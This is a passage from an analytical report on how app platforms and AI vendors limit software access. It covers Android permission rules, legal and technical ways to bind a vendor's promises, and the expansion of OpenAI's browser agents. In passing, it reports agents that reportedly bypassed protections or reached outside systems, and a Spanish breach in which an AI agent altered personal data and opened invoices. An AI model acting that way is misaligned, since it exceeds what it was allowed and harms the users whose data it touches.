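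For its most sensitive scopes, such as those for reading Gmail messages, Google generally requires developers whose servers handle the data to pass regular security assessments by an independent firm. The intrusion that exposed Drift's customers happened at the vendor, where an assessor may find weaknesses that customers can't see. The assessment doesn't itself reduce an application's access, but the recurring expense gives developers a reason to give up sensitive scopes, whereas an ordinary unused permission costs nothing to keep. Counting the developers who gave up such scopes when an assessment came due would show how strong that incentive is.

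## Store rules, warnings to developers and run-time prompts

Google has tried three ways of getting Android developers to give up access they don't need. Developers removed permissions in all three cases, so permission creep can be reversed, but the effects differed greatly in size. Google barred most apps from reading text messages and call logs, which by its own count cut the number of apps with that access by 98%. It also warned developers about unusual permissions, which seems to have made a difference to about one in seven of the apps that received the warning. The third measure made apps ask for dangerous permissions while running. After apps adopted these prompts, the permissions they could most easily do without fell by 6%.

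### A warning based on similar apps

Peddinti and colleagues built a system that finds permissions an app may not need by comparing it with others that do much the same job. It works in four steps:

1. The system collects the app's name, category and description, translated into English if necessary. It adds up to ten related apps, identified from what visitors to the store click on.
2. A language model trained on this material assigns a list of 200 numbers to every app and every word. Chess and checkers apps get similar numbers because both kinds of description mention boards, games and pieces.
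3. The system measures the distance between two apps as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. The app nearest to Gmail was another email app, at 0.41, while a chess app was at 0.85. The nearest 150 to 200 apps form the comparison group.
4. If fewer than 1% of the group request a permission, the developer who requests it gets a warning. Google raised this threshold to 3% in September 2018.

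In a group of 200, the original threshold meant that at most one similar app requested the permission, and the later threshold meant that at most five did. To check the groups, 17 Google employees rated the similarity of more than 400 pairs of apps without knowing which method had matched them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system's pairs averaged 0.81, compared with 0.51 for a method that used only descriptions.

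The warning appears in a report on automated tests that developers can run before publishing. Developers can ignore the warning, but it states that users prefer apps with fewer permissions and that unnecessary ones "can affect your app's visibility on Google Play", so some may have acted on it because they feared a lower ranking.

Between August 2017 and February 2019, Google warned the developers of 19,215 apps about 28,446 permissions. The developers removed only 20% of those permissions, but they also removed 45,866 that the warnings hadn't named. They removed access to the phone's list of accounts from 65% of the apps warned about it, but removed camera access from only 7% of the apps warned about that.

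Peddinti and colleagues compared the warned apps with two other groups:

| Group | Apps | Share that removed a permission | Permissions removed per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual permissions, warning shown | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permissions, no warning shown | About 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual permissions | Over 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

The 12,000 unwarned apps are the best guide to what would have happened without a warning, because they also had unusual permissions to remove. Their developers did not receive the test report and so never saw a warning. The difference of 14 percentage points, or roughly 2,700 apps, is therefore a better estimate of the warning's effect than the full 59%.

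Even that estimate may be too high, since Google did not choose at random who saw the warning. Developers who test their apps before release may be more careful than others, or may publish more updates and so have more chances to remove a permission. Google could have settled the question by withholding the warning from a random half of the apps that qualified for it. The study also counted removals without subtracting additions, so an app that dropped one permission and gained two would count as a success.

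Peddinti and colleagues calculated that the removals affected over 55 billion app installs. They added up the installs of every warned app that removed a permission and assumed that all users had updated. Someone with five of these apps counts five times, and the total includes removals that would have happened without a warning. The 19,215 apps were less than 1% of the more than two million in the store.

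The system misses more unnecessary permissions than Peddinti and colleagues acknowledge. They write that it would miss one if more than 97% of similar apps requested it, but by their own rule it stops warning developers once 3% do. If ten of the 200 apps most like a flashlight ask for location, none of their developers will receive a warning about it. Peddinti, Taft and colleagues (2020) add in *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* that a warning may disappear when similar apps change their behavior. The system can therefore identify an app that has added more permissions than its competitors, but it can't detect unnecessary permissions that have spread through a whole category.

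### The rule on text messages and call logs

Google gave developers much less choice over text messages and call logs. On October 8, 2018, it announced that only the app the user had selected as the default for texting could read text messages, and only the default phone app could read call logs (Bankhead, 2018). Enforcement was to begin 90 days later.

Developers of other apps had to remove the permissions or apply for an exception, and Google could take their apps out of the store if they did neither. Google now also accepts default assistant apps, and may grant a temporary exception when an app's core function needs the access and there is no alternative. Possible exceptions include backup, caller identification and syncing messages between devices. Google refuses access for call recording, predictive keyboards, family locators and market research, among other uses.

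For some features, developers could switch to a narrower method. An app that confirms a user's phone number by text can use a function that retrieves the verification code without any permission. An app that lets people invite friends can open the phone's messaging app with the invitation already written.

In *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019*, Ahn (2020) reported a 98% decrease in apps accessing this data and wrote that the remaining 2% needed it for their core function. This is by far the largest reduction reported for any permission discussed so far. But Ahn didn't give the starting number, the dates compared or Google's counting method. The figure doesn't distinguish developers who removed the permission from those whose apps left the store. It also counts apps rather than users, and the apps that kept access, such as messaging and phone apps, may be among the most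 used.

The exact figure is uncertain because of these omissions, but developers' complaints leave little doubt that many apps lost access. According to XDA Developers' *Google’s restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions are forcing some apps to abandon*, Google refused a permissions request from EasyJoin Pro, which lets people send texts and manage calls from another device. Connecting devices was a permitted use, but the reviewer decided that the app's core function didn't need the permissions. Some customers had paid for the Pro version because of these features. The developer of ACR, a call recorder, also reported a refusal.

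Access to calls and messages was harder to justify for Tasker, an app that automates actions on a phone, such as sending a text message when some condition is met. Google first refused its request, partly because the reviewer considered this access unnecessary for the app's core function. XDA Developers pointed out that the core function of such an app is to do whatever its user wants, so any single action looks secondary. Google then added automation apps to the exceptions and had approved Tasker by January 4, 2019. Join, another app from the same developer, was still under review at that point.

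The refusals show a problem with judging need by an app's main purpose. A text-message feature can qualify if it is all the app does, but may not if the app has ten other features. XDA Developers suggested that developers could respond by moving the feature into a separate app, where it would become the core function. Each app would then hold less access, as least privilege recommends, but the developer would have to maintain two apps and the user would have to install both.

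The rule also overrides informed consent. People who understood what EasyJoin did and wanted it to manage their messages could no longer get that feature in the version from Google's store. However, users rarely withdraw permissions they have granted, and Google had no easy way to allow the feature only for careful users. Android Authority called the policy divisive and noted that it had hobbled legitimate automation and phone-tracking apps.

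Google has kept the rule for eight years and is making it stricter. On January 27, 2027, it will end an exception that lets apps read the call log to verify an account through a phone call. If the inference's fourth premise means that outside restraint never works, this case refutes it, because developers who wanted to keep the access could not do so by waiting for Google to drop the rule.

### Run-time prompts, and the apps that postponed them

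Chrome's re-consent rule applies to every extension, but when Google introduced run-time prompts with Android 6 in 2015, it let developers decide when to adopt them. Every app declares which version of Android it targets. If an app targeted an older version, Android asked for all the app's permissions at installation, even on a new phone, and the developer could still publish updates.

In *Delaying Informed Consent*, Mayya and Viswanathan used this choice to find out which developers wanted to avoid the prompts. They installed 13,599 popular apps on simulated phones and updated them every month from April 2016 to March 2018, recording each app's permissions and target version. They grouped apps with similar uses and called a dangerous permission essential if more than 75% of the apps in a group requested it. The average app had 0.74 essential permissions and 2.71 non-essential ones.

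Apps with more non-essential permissions, relative to the harmless ones they held, were slower to move to Android 6. Essential permissions made no difference. Mayya and Viswanathan found that the apps that delayed this move had not delayed the move to Android 5, where users still granted permissions at installation. This is good evidence that the developers wanted to keep the access, rather than that they were slow to adopt new versions in general.

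The label "non-essential" is broad, however. Mayya and Viswanathan set the boundary at 75% of similar apps, so if half of all fitness apps request location, they would class it as non-essential even for a fitness app that maps the user's runs. Google's warning system would not flag the same request, because its boundary is 3% of similar apps or less.

The researchers matched 2,628 apps that moved to Android 6 with 2,628 similar apps that had not. The apps that moved reduced their non-essential permissions by an average of 0.163, or 6%, relative to the others, which is about one permission for every six apps. Their essential permissions did not change significantly.

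Apps that adopted run-time prompts late dropped more non-essential permissions than early adopters, about 0.18 each compared with 0.10. Mayya and Viswanathan think users had learned to refuse requests that made no sense to them. Late adopters may also have had more non-essential permissions to begin with. Refusals may not have caused the overall reduction, because developers have to review their permission requests when they adopt run-time prompts, and some may have found ones they had forgotten.

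The 2025 version of *Delaying Informed Consent* adds that apps with in-app advertising were more likely to delay, and that delay led to a significant loss of downloads and lower ratings. NYU Stern's *To Upgrade, or Not to Upgrade?* attributes the losses to Google's store making these apps less visible and to users increasingly noticing that they had no chance to refuse. The developers may have judged the data worth the lost downloads. Some may also have been unaware of the penalty, since Mayya and Viswanathan advise platforms to make sure developers know about it.

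The delay continued despite the penalty and users' displeasure, until Google required every update published in its store from November 1, 2018 to target at least Android 8. More than 150,000 apps added support for run-time permissions during 2018, according to *Expanding target API level requirements in 2019* (Cunningham, 2019). Developers could still avoid the change by not updating their apps, since existing apps stayed available.

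Cunningham reported that over 95% of the spyware Google detected outside the store deliberately targeted versions before Android 6 to avoid the prompts. Google's *Behavior changes* explains that phones with Android 14 or later block the installation of such apps. Bayton notes that this does not affect apps already on a phone. Google therefore took several more versions of Android to close an exception it had created to make the change easier for developers.

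Run-time prompts depend on users making sensible decisions. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox*, a study of Android users in China, raises the concern that prompts interrupt people in the middle of a task and may undermine meaningful consent. Someone who has just pressed a button to photograph a receipt will probably allow the camera without thinking about what else the app might do with it.

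### Withdrawal from unused apps

Before Android 11, an app kept a dangerous permission until the user revoked it, cleared the app's data or uninstalled the app, according to XDA Developers' *Google will expand the permission auto-reset feature to Android 6.0+ devices*. Android 11, released in 2020, began to withdraw permissions automatically from apps that nobody had opened for some time (at least three months, according to 9to5Google). Google later extended the feature to phones running Android 6 to 10.

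Google's *App hibernation* explains that the effect is the same as if the user had denied each permission in the phone's settings. A user who reopens the app has to answer its permission requests again. A travel app used for one vacation therefore loses access to the user's location automatically, unlike a company's forgotten integrations.

Automatic withdrawal limits the risk from forgotten apps, but it doesn't reduce excess access in apps that people use. A flashlight app that someone opens once a month can keep its location permission indefinitely. A withdrawn permission also stays in the app's manifest, just as it does when users revoke it themselves, and the developer has little reason to remove it.

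### Narrower ways to share photos, contacts and location

Before Android 17, an app that needed one phone number had to ask for the user's whole contact list, as Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts* (2026) points out. Google now builds a narrower method of access first, then restricts the broad permission to apps that can't work without it.

The most advanced example is Android's photo picker, a screen on which the user selects particular pictures and the app receives only those. In October 2023, Google announced that apps would need to justify any request for broad access to photos and videos. All developers had to comply by May 28, 2025, according to Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives*. A gallery app can qualify for broad access because it manages the whole collection, but an app does not qualify merely because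 it has its own screen for choosing pictures.

Android 17 extends the method to contacts and location. *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies* (Manuel, 2026) announced a contact picker and a button that gives an app the user's precise location for a single action, such as finding a nearby store. Developers who want their apps to have the full contact list or lasting access to precise location will have to explain why the narrower method is not enough. Google says apps may not request location solely for advertising or analytics.

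Google has postponed the contacts and location rules from October 28, 2026, the date it listed in July, to January 27, 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect. The requirements to use the contact picker and the location button apply to apps that target Android 17, so developers can delay compliance by targeting an older version, as they could with Android 6. But Google's store now requires updates to target a recent version, so the delay should be shorter for apps that are still being updated.

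The location rule has already changed the default for some developers. Adalo announced in *New Location Permission Options When Publishing Android Apps* that its app-building tool would now request only approximate location by default, though developers who need precise location can still select it. Many developers never change a default, as GitHub's workflow permissions showed, so a narrow default may prevent more unnecessary requests than a warning would.

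Google's overall figures for these efforts are hard to interpret. Google reported that it had prevented 1.3 million apps from getting excessive or unnecessary access to sensitive data in 2024, and over 255,000 in 2025, about 80% fewer. Developers may have requested less access, perhaps because Google now warns them about permissions while they write code. Google may also have caught fewer excessive requests or changed its definition of them. Comparing the number of apps with full access to photos before the picker rule and after May 2025 would be much more informative.

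### Who bears the cost

Each measure changes a different part of the developer's calculation, and the costs fall on different people.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | How a developer can keep the access |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about unusual permissions | Developers who choose to act on it | Ignore the warning |
| Rule on text messages and call logs | Developers who lose features, and users who relied on them | Become the default app or qualify for an exception |
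| Run-time prompts | Users who have to decide, and developers whose requests they refuse | Persuade the user |
| Automatic withdrawal | Users who return to an app after a long absence | Give people a reason to open the app |
| Photo and contact pickers | Google, which builds them, and developers who adapt their apps | Show that the picker is insufficient |

The warning is the least burdensome measure, but developers keep most of the permissions it flags. They learn which permissions they can probably remove safely, but the warning hardly changes what they earn from keeping them. The rule on text messages works because removing a permission lets developers stay in the store, which is worth more to most of them than avoiding repair work or keeping advertising income. It also does the most damage when Google misjudges an app.

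Pickers avoid much of this conflict. Once a feature works without the broad permission, the developer can no longer cite the feature to justify holding it, and would gain only the extra data. Users lose little, since they can still share a photo or invite a friend. But Google has to design a picker for each type of data, and Android 17 was the first version with a contacts picker that developers must use. Pickers also offer little help to apps that act without the user present, such as backup services.

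### The store owner's own interests

A company that limits other developers' access may exempt its own software. Automatic withdrawal of permissions excludes some system apps that users don't actively launch, according to TechNadu's *Google Is Going to Reset App Permissions on Older Android Versions Too*. The exclusion has a practical purpose, since a phone could malfunction if a background component lost its permissions after three months. But it also covers software that tends to start with wide access, as Wei and colleagues found when they examined preinstalled apps.

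Google also sells advertising, and may benefit when competing advertisers lose data that Google can get in other ways. The rule on text messages favors default apps, which helps any company whose phone or messaging app comes preinstalled as the default. It is also harder for new companies to offer protection from fraudulent texts, because Google grants the exception for that purpose only to developers with a record of significant protection for users.

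These interests affect how much to trust the evidence, though they don't undo the reductions in other companies' access. Google's employees evaluated the developer warning, and Google is the only source for the 98% fall. University researchers studied run-time prompts and found the smallest effect of the three. Establishing favoritism would require comparing how Google treats its own apps with how it treats competitors' apps that ask for the same permissions for the same purpose.

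Exceptions for assistants will make that comparison more important. Google lists "AI-driven agents that require deep access to contacts databases" among the uses for which a developer may request access to a user's full contact list. Any developer may apply under this category, but Google, which has its own assistant, decides which applications to approve.

Google can also change these rules by itself. App developers cannot lift the restriction on text messages, but Google created the exception for automation apps less than three months after announcing the rule. Unless data protection law or some other outside duty prevents it, Google could exempt its own products just as quickly.

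## When a promise of narrow scope binds its maker

A vendor that promises to keep its AI agent narrow can usually change its mind as freely as Google can change its store's rules. Law, software design and outside review can each limit that freedom, but none guarantees that a later release will stay narrow.

### Four kinds of restriction

Suppose a company sells an agent that sorts email but doesn't send any. If sending is off until the user turns it on, the restriction is a default setting. If the company announces at release that the agent can't send email, the restriction is a launch limit, like the one OpenAI set when it launched its Atlas browser with an agent that could not download files. If the company says the agent will never send email, it has made a narrow-scope commitment, which covers later versions too.

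A limit is binding if the vendor cannot lift it alone, easily or unnoticed. This depends on what the vendor is able to do, whatever it has promised, so a promise may or may not be binding. A limit present at launch can also be binding without any promise, for example if the email provider gives outside agents no way to send messages.

How firmly a restriction binds a vendor depends on who can lift it, what the vendor would lose if it were lifted, and who would notice. Few restrictions are strong on all three counts.

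| Where the email restriction is | Who can lift it | Cost to the vendor | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | The user, or the vendor in an update | Almost nothing | Users who check their settings |
| Sentence in a help page | The vendor | A few minutes' editing | Anyone who kept the old page |
| Published policy that the vendor may revise | The vendor | Criticism, and legal risk if the change covers data it already holds | People who compare versions |
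| Clause in a contract with a business customer | The vendor and the customer together | Damages or a lost customer, if the vendor breaks it | The customer, if it checks what the agent does |
| Restriction built into an operating system | The system's maker | Persuading the maker, or leaving the platform | The maker, and developers who follow its changes |

Consumer contracts often let the vendor amend the terms after giving notice, which makes a contractual promise of narrow scope little better than a revisable policy. A large company can get that provision removed, but an individual subscriber can't. An operating system's restrictions also don't bind a vendor that makes the operating system.

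The answer to the last question depends on the activity as well as the document. If an agent starts sending email, the user may see the messages in the sent folder, but if it starts reading old messages it has no reason to open, it may leave no trace that the user would find.

### Purpose and necessity in European law

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets out two principles that bear on scope. The regulation has governed personal data in the EU since May 2018. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way incompatible with them. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* explains that data minimization requires the company to collect and process only what it needs for the purpose.

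Purpose limitation targets function creep, and data minimization targets much of what overprivilege makes possible, but neither forbids permission creep. If it had a legal basis, the email company could add a sending feature, state the new purpose and collect whatever data the feature needs. It would have more trouble using the same messages to build advertising profiles, though lawyers can argue about which purposes are compatible with the original one.

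Breaking the law can be expensive for a company, but enforcement may take years. In November 2018, consumer organizations in seven countries complained about how Google collected location data on Android phones. *Ireland fines Google €403m over location data flagged in 2018* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ireland's regulator fined Google €403 million on September 21, 2026, and gave it six months to change its processing. The decision covered 620 days, so the fine comes to about €650,000 per day.

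The regulator found that two of Google's features had processed location data unlawfully, without enough transparency and for longer than necessary. It also faulted a third feature on transparency and accountability. Google replied that the case concerned old policies it had since updated. A company that expects a penalty eight years later may still decide the data is worth having now.

Legislators can also loosen the rules, and an AI vendor can lobby them to do so, though it can't change the GDPR alone or in secret. On the day of the fine, the privacy group noyb published a draft from the Council of the European Union that would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they had a "legitimate interest". The draft removed an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed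 digital changes* (2026) reports that campaigners warned the proposals put AI companies' interests above citizens' rights.

### Whether the GDPR changed what apps request

Momen, Hatamian and Fritsch, in *Did app privacy improve after the GDPR?*, compared 50 popular Android apps before and after the law took effect. They recorded the dangerous permissions in each app's manifest in November 2017 and again a little over a year later. They also installed the apps on phones that were left idle and logged how often each app used its permissions in March 2017 and December 2018.

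Apps dropped a type of dangerous permission in 44 cases and added one in fewer cases, including four for the camera and three for the microphone. Researchers had found the opposite pattern in popular apps in Android's early years. Weather apps dropped the most permissions. On the idle phones, apps used most permissions less often, but used storage and body sensors more. Social and messaging apps kept nearly all their dangerous permissions but used many of them less.

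The study can't show that the GDPR caused any of this, because it has no comparison group and other things changed in the same months. Momen and colleagues point to newspaper stories that exposed weather apps for collecting and sharing data. They attribute the fall in text-message permissions partly to the declining popularity of texting, but Google had also announced its restriction on those permissions in October 2018, two months before the second round of measurements began.

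Google had also just begun requiring updated apps to support run-time prompts. An app that waits to ask for location until the user opens a feature will not use location on an idle phone, even if it collects as much as before when the phone is in use. Momen and colleagues acknowledge that idle apps may not yet have asked for some permissions. They conclude that app privacy improved moderately, but call their findings inconclusive on whether legal compliance shows in app behavior.

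A better study would compare these apps over the same period with apps available only outside the European Union. Even that comparison might understate the law's effect, since a developer who cleaned up an app for European users might use the same code in products sold elsewhere.

### European regulators and AI agents

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has moved faster on AI agents than it did on location data. On December 4, 2026, its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train AI models on private messages, using data that their agents or similar personalized tools extracted from users' email and messaging accounts. The commission had told the companies that such training would violate the GDPR. It had begun discussing agents with them only weeks earlier.

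This promise has some binding force because the companies can't resume the plan without risking action from a regulator that has already told them it is illegal. But the statement doesn't name the companies, so their customers can't tell who made the promise or check whether they keep it. The promise also covers only what the companies do with messages, and the agents still have access to them. As the Data Protection Commission points out, people who write to someone with an agent will probably not know that it can read what they send.

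Britain's Information Commissioner's Office is at an earlier stage. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten companies had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data, such as explaining more clearly how they use it. The office then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about tests and deployments in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections or reached outside systems. In September, Spain's regulator reported the first breach notification it had received about an AI agent. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent had altered personal data and opened invoices. An enquiry or a notification may lead to a penalty, but it does not itself restrict what an agent can do.

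Other laws push toward wider access. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) describes emergency measures to protect competition in the market for agents. A regulator concerned about monopoly may want more companies' agents to reach a messaging service than a regulator concerned about privacy would.

### Changed terms in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. In 2004 it settled its first case about a material change to a privacy policy, according to Loeb & Loeb (2024). The FTC charged that Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, had changed its policy to allow sharing customers' data with other companies, without telling customers or getting their consent.

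The case against 1Health, a genetic testing company formerly called Vitagene, shows how a revisable policy can become a binding limit. The company had told customers that it would share their health data only in limited circumstances, for example with their doctors. In 2020 it rewrote the policy to allow sharing with supermarket chains and supplement makers too, and applied the change to data it already held.

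Under the settlement the FTC proposed in 2023, 1Health may share health data only with the customer's express consent, regardless of the policy in force when the customer supplied the data. Anyone who buys the business must agree by contract to follow the order. Browser extensions lack this protection, and their users may never learn of a sale. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $50,120. The original payment was only $75,000, about the price of 290 of 1Health's most expensive test kits.

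In February 2024, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI, warning that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data to train AI and discloses this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The warning is about hidden changes to how companies treat data that customers have already handed over. It would not apply to a vendor that prominently announces a broader agent and asks users to agree, even if the vendor had once promised to keep the agent narrow.

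A company may also break a promise for years before a regulator acts. In March 2026, the FTC filed a complaint alleging that the dating service OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with location data, contrary to its privacy policy. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* dates the incident to 2014 and identifies the recipient as Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match had taken extensive steps to conceal the sharing. The settlement forbids them to misrepresent their data practices but includes no financial penalty. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them.

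According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about what they can do. A vendor that claimed its agent could not send email when it could would seem to be making the kind of false statement the FTC still pursues. But the FTC's AI cases also include quite different disputes, such as its accusation that the startup Air AI misled small businesses about earnings and refunds. CFO Dive reports that the company's operators will pay $50,000 of an $18 million judgment because they can't afford the rest.

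### Software that can give up access but not regain it

A legal limit works by making a change costly, whereas an operating system can make an action impossible. OpenBSD, a free operating system, has a function called pledge that lets a program restrict itself. OpenBSD's *pledge(2)*, the manual page for the function, describes how it works:

1. The program calls pledge with a list of what it will need from then on, such as reading files or using the network. The list draws on about three dozen categories.
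2. The operating system makes everything else unavailable to the program.
3. If the program tries to use something it gave up, the operating system usually kills it.
4. The program can call pledge again to give up more, but it can't get anything back.

For example, a program that displays pictures might open the picture file, give up access to the network and to all other files, and only then process the image. If an attacker has hidden malicious code in the picture and takes over the program, that code can't read the user's documents or send them anywhere. Even the developer can't restore the access while the program is running.

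However, the restriction lasts only for that run of the program. A program that keeps the right to start other programs can also start one with no restrictions, unless it set limits for the new program beforehand. The developer writes the list, so the next release can add categories or drop the call to pledge. Pledge therefore protects users from attackers and programming errors, but not from a developer who decides to expand the product.

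The same function binds the developer if someone else sets the limits. Suppose a company's administrator writes a small program that limits what a vendor's program may do before starting it. A later release could try to use the network, but OpenBSD would not allow it. The vendor would have to persuade the administrator to change the limits, much as a Chrome extension developer has to persuade users to accept an update that triggers a warning.

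### Data that stays on the user's device

A vendor can also design a product so that the data never reaches the vendor. The Timeline feature in Google Maps records where a user has been. According to Rijo, Google moved these records onto users' devices and cut the default storage period from 18 months to three.

If the only copy of the records is on the user's phone, Google can't start using them for a new purpose merely by rewriting a policy. It would have to release an update that uploads them, and researchers who examine the app's code or network traffic might notice. Even then, the update could upload only about three months of history from a user who had kept the default setting. With central storage, the company could have used 18 months of records without changing anything on users' phones.

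Processing data on the user's device limits what reaches the vendor, but the program may have as much access as before. An email agent that runs entirely on the user's computer still needs to read the mail, and if it has permission to delete or send messages, it could do so by mistake. A promise to keep data on the device is harder to break than a promise about how the vendor will use data on its own servers, but the vendor still writes the updates and can end either promise with a new release.

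### Reviewers outside the company

Reviewers can examine the new release itself. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives some extensions a "Recommended" badge after checking their quality and security. Every new version of these extensions must pass a full technical review, which can take up to two weeks, before Mozilla's store will publish it, according to Mozilla's *Recommended extensions*. Developers can't pay to join the program, according to Mozilla's *About Add-on Badges*.

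Maddock, the developer who lost 50,000 Chrome users to a permission prompt, also had a Recommended extension in Firefox. He wrote that Mozilla's reviewers gave him technical feedback when something wasn't quite right. He didn't need the extra permission in Firefox, but suspected the reviewers would have given him useful advice if he had. A reviewer who understands the code might suggest a way to build the feature with less access, which a prompt to the user can't do.

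Human review is too expensive to cover everything. Mozilla once reviewed every extension before release, but developers waited weeks or months. In 2020, it could guarantee human review for only about 100 of the more than 20,000 extensions in its store, while developers submitted over 20,000 new versions a month (Mozilla's *Openness and security*). It later extended human review before approval to extensions with very many users, according to a notice quoted on its support forum in *AMO review changes to high impact extensions*.

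Review binds a developer only partly. Mozilla's reviewers judge whether an extension is safe and follows Mozilla's policies, so they may approve a version that does far more than the original. A developer who finds the process too slow can also give up the badge and publish under the ordinary rules. The developer would then lose the new users the badge brought in, who may be numerous because Mozilla promotes these extensions.

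Anyone can act as the reviewer of open-source software. OpenBSD's developers publish each revision of their code and manuals, including the manual page on pledge, *pledge.2*. A reader can compare an old version of that page with the current one and find, for example, that the developers have withdrawn a category that gave programs limited access to temporary files. If a project adds access that some users dislike, those users can keep the old version or publish a fork, which is a copy without the change.

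But someone has to read the changes, and whoever maintains a fork has to keep adding security fixes. Open code also gives users less power over a product that runs partly on the vendor's servers. Users could restore the old version of an email agent's app, but not the old version of a model that runs on those servers.

### Limits that also block improvements

The main objection to binding limits is that vendors often have good reasons to expand a product. Maddock lost users over a feature he considered harmless. Mozilla's full review delayed harmless updates along with dangerous ones. If the email company had permanently prevented its agent from sending messages, customers who later wanted automatic replies would have to switch to another product, perhaps one with fewer safeguards.

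One reply is that a limit can be binding without being permanent if the vendor has to follow a visible procedure to lift it. 1Health can share health data with a new kind of partner if its customers expressly agree. On May 15, 2026, X Corp., which runs the social network X, petitioned the FTC to set aside or modify a 2022 order that requires regular reports on its handling of user data. Because the petition was public, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could argue against it (Budington, 2026, *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*).

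A visible procedure can still produce a bad decision. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of letting subscribers generate fake reviews. Mondaq reports that the agency cited the Trump administration's AI policy. The agency acted openly, but Rytr's customers and competitors could not stop it. Asking users for approval instead is also unreliable, because many approve requests just to dismiss the screen.

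The reply is most convincing for features people choose to turn on. Someone who wants automatic replies can approve sending when they first need it, and someone who doesn't can refuse and keep the rest of the product. It is less convincing for new uses of data the vendor already has, such as training a model on stored messages. The user sees no new feature and has little basis for judging the request, so the decision depends more on a regulator or reviewer who can examine what the vendor does with the data.

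## What became of launch limits in AI agent products

In October 2025, OpenAI launched an AI agent in its Atlas browser and announced what the agent could not do. By December 2026, OpenAI's agents could do most of those things, usually with the user's approval. OpenAI had never promised that the limits would last. It closed Atlas within ten months of launching it and built the wider access into the products that replaced it.

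### What the Atlas agent could not do

Atlas was a Mac web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent mode let ChatGPT open tabs and click on the user's behalf, for example to order a recipe's ingredients from a grocery store. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), said the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach the user's other apps and files. The agent would also pause on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, to make sure the user was watching.

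The browser's release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), gave a longer list of limits. The agent also could not use saved passwords or autofill data, or read or write ChatGPT's memories, the details ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations. Atlas did not add the pages the agent visited to the user's browsing history.

Despite the limit on passwords, the agent could act on any site where the user was already signed in, because it worked in the user's own browser. For example, it could read the user's webmail without the password. Users could prevent this by choosing a logged-out mode.

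Neither document promised that the limits would stay. Both used the present tense to describe what the agent "cannot" do, and the announcement ended by calling the release "just the start". In July 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson had likewise told Sherwood News that an earlier agent would refuse high-risk tasks such as banking "for now".

### Seventeen updates to Atlas

OpenAI published notes on 17 updates to Atlas between October 23, 2025 and March 10, 2026. In those notes, it did not report lifting any limit on the agent. One update, on October 28, tightened the agent's access by giving it a clipboard separate from the user's, so it presumably could not read a password the user had just copied.

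Other updates let the agent do more without requiring OpenAI to change its list of limits. In January 2026, OpenAI let users import cookies from Chrome. Cookies often keep people signed in to websites, so anyone who imported them probably gave the agent more accounts to act on. In February, OpenAI made the agent more persistent at tedious tasks, such as searching hundreds of emails for to-do items.

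### ChatGPT Work and the end of Atlas

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks such as researching a question and preparing a report. The Atlas agent could not use local files or other desktop apps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Work could use both with the user's permission in a new app for Mac and Windows.

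The new app had its own browser, in which ChatGPT could download files. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that ChatGPT "may ask" before saving one. The user and ChatGPT shared the browser, which also supported extensions, autofill and password management, but the guide doesn't make clear which of these features ChatGPT itself could use. When a site required a password, ChatGPT waited for the user to sign in.

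OpenAI scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on August 9, 2026, and its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it is no longer in service. Anyone who preferred an agent with the old limits could not keep using it.

OpenAI added two more kinds of access to the desktop app that month. Computer History, introduced on August 13, records what a user does in selected apps and websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it later. It is off by default and takes no screenshots. OpenAI at first withheld it from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but opened it to Pro subscribers there a week later. On August 20, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT Work read and search the text messages on a Mac, and send new ones. By default, the user has to approve each message and its recipients.

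### From public pages to signed-in accounts in 47 days

On phones and on the web, ChatGPT Work used a different browser, which ran on OpenAI's computers and began with tighter limits than Atlas. In July, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said this cloud browser worked only on public pages. It did not accept passwords, use a password manager, sign in to websites or complete payments, and it stopped if a task required any of these. The guide used the words "at launch" four times, which suggested that the limits would change.

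The first came quickly. On August 25, 47 days after introducing ChatGPT Work, OpenAI announced that Plus and Pro subscribers could use the agent on some websites that require signing in. A later version of the same guide describes how this works:

1. The agent reaches a sign-in page and pauses.
2. A second AI model checks the request, and the place where the user's details will go, for signs of phishing.
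3. The user can check the website's address and a preview of the form, then enters a username and password, and a security code if the site requires one.
4. The form sends these details directly to the cloud browser. The agent's model doesn't see the username or password, and OpenAI doesn't store them.
5. The agent continues in the signed-in session, which stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

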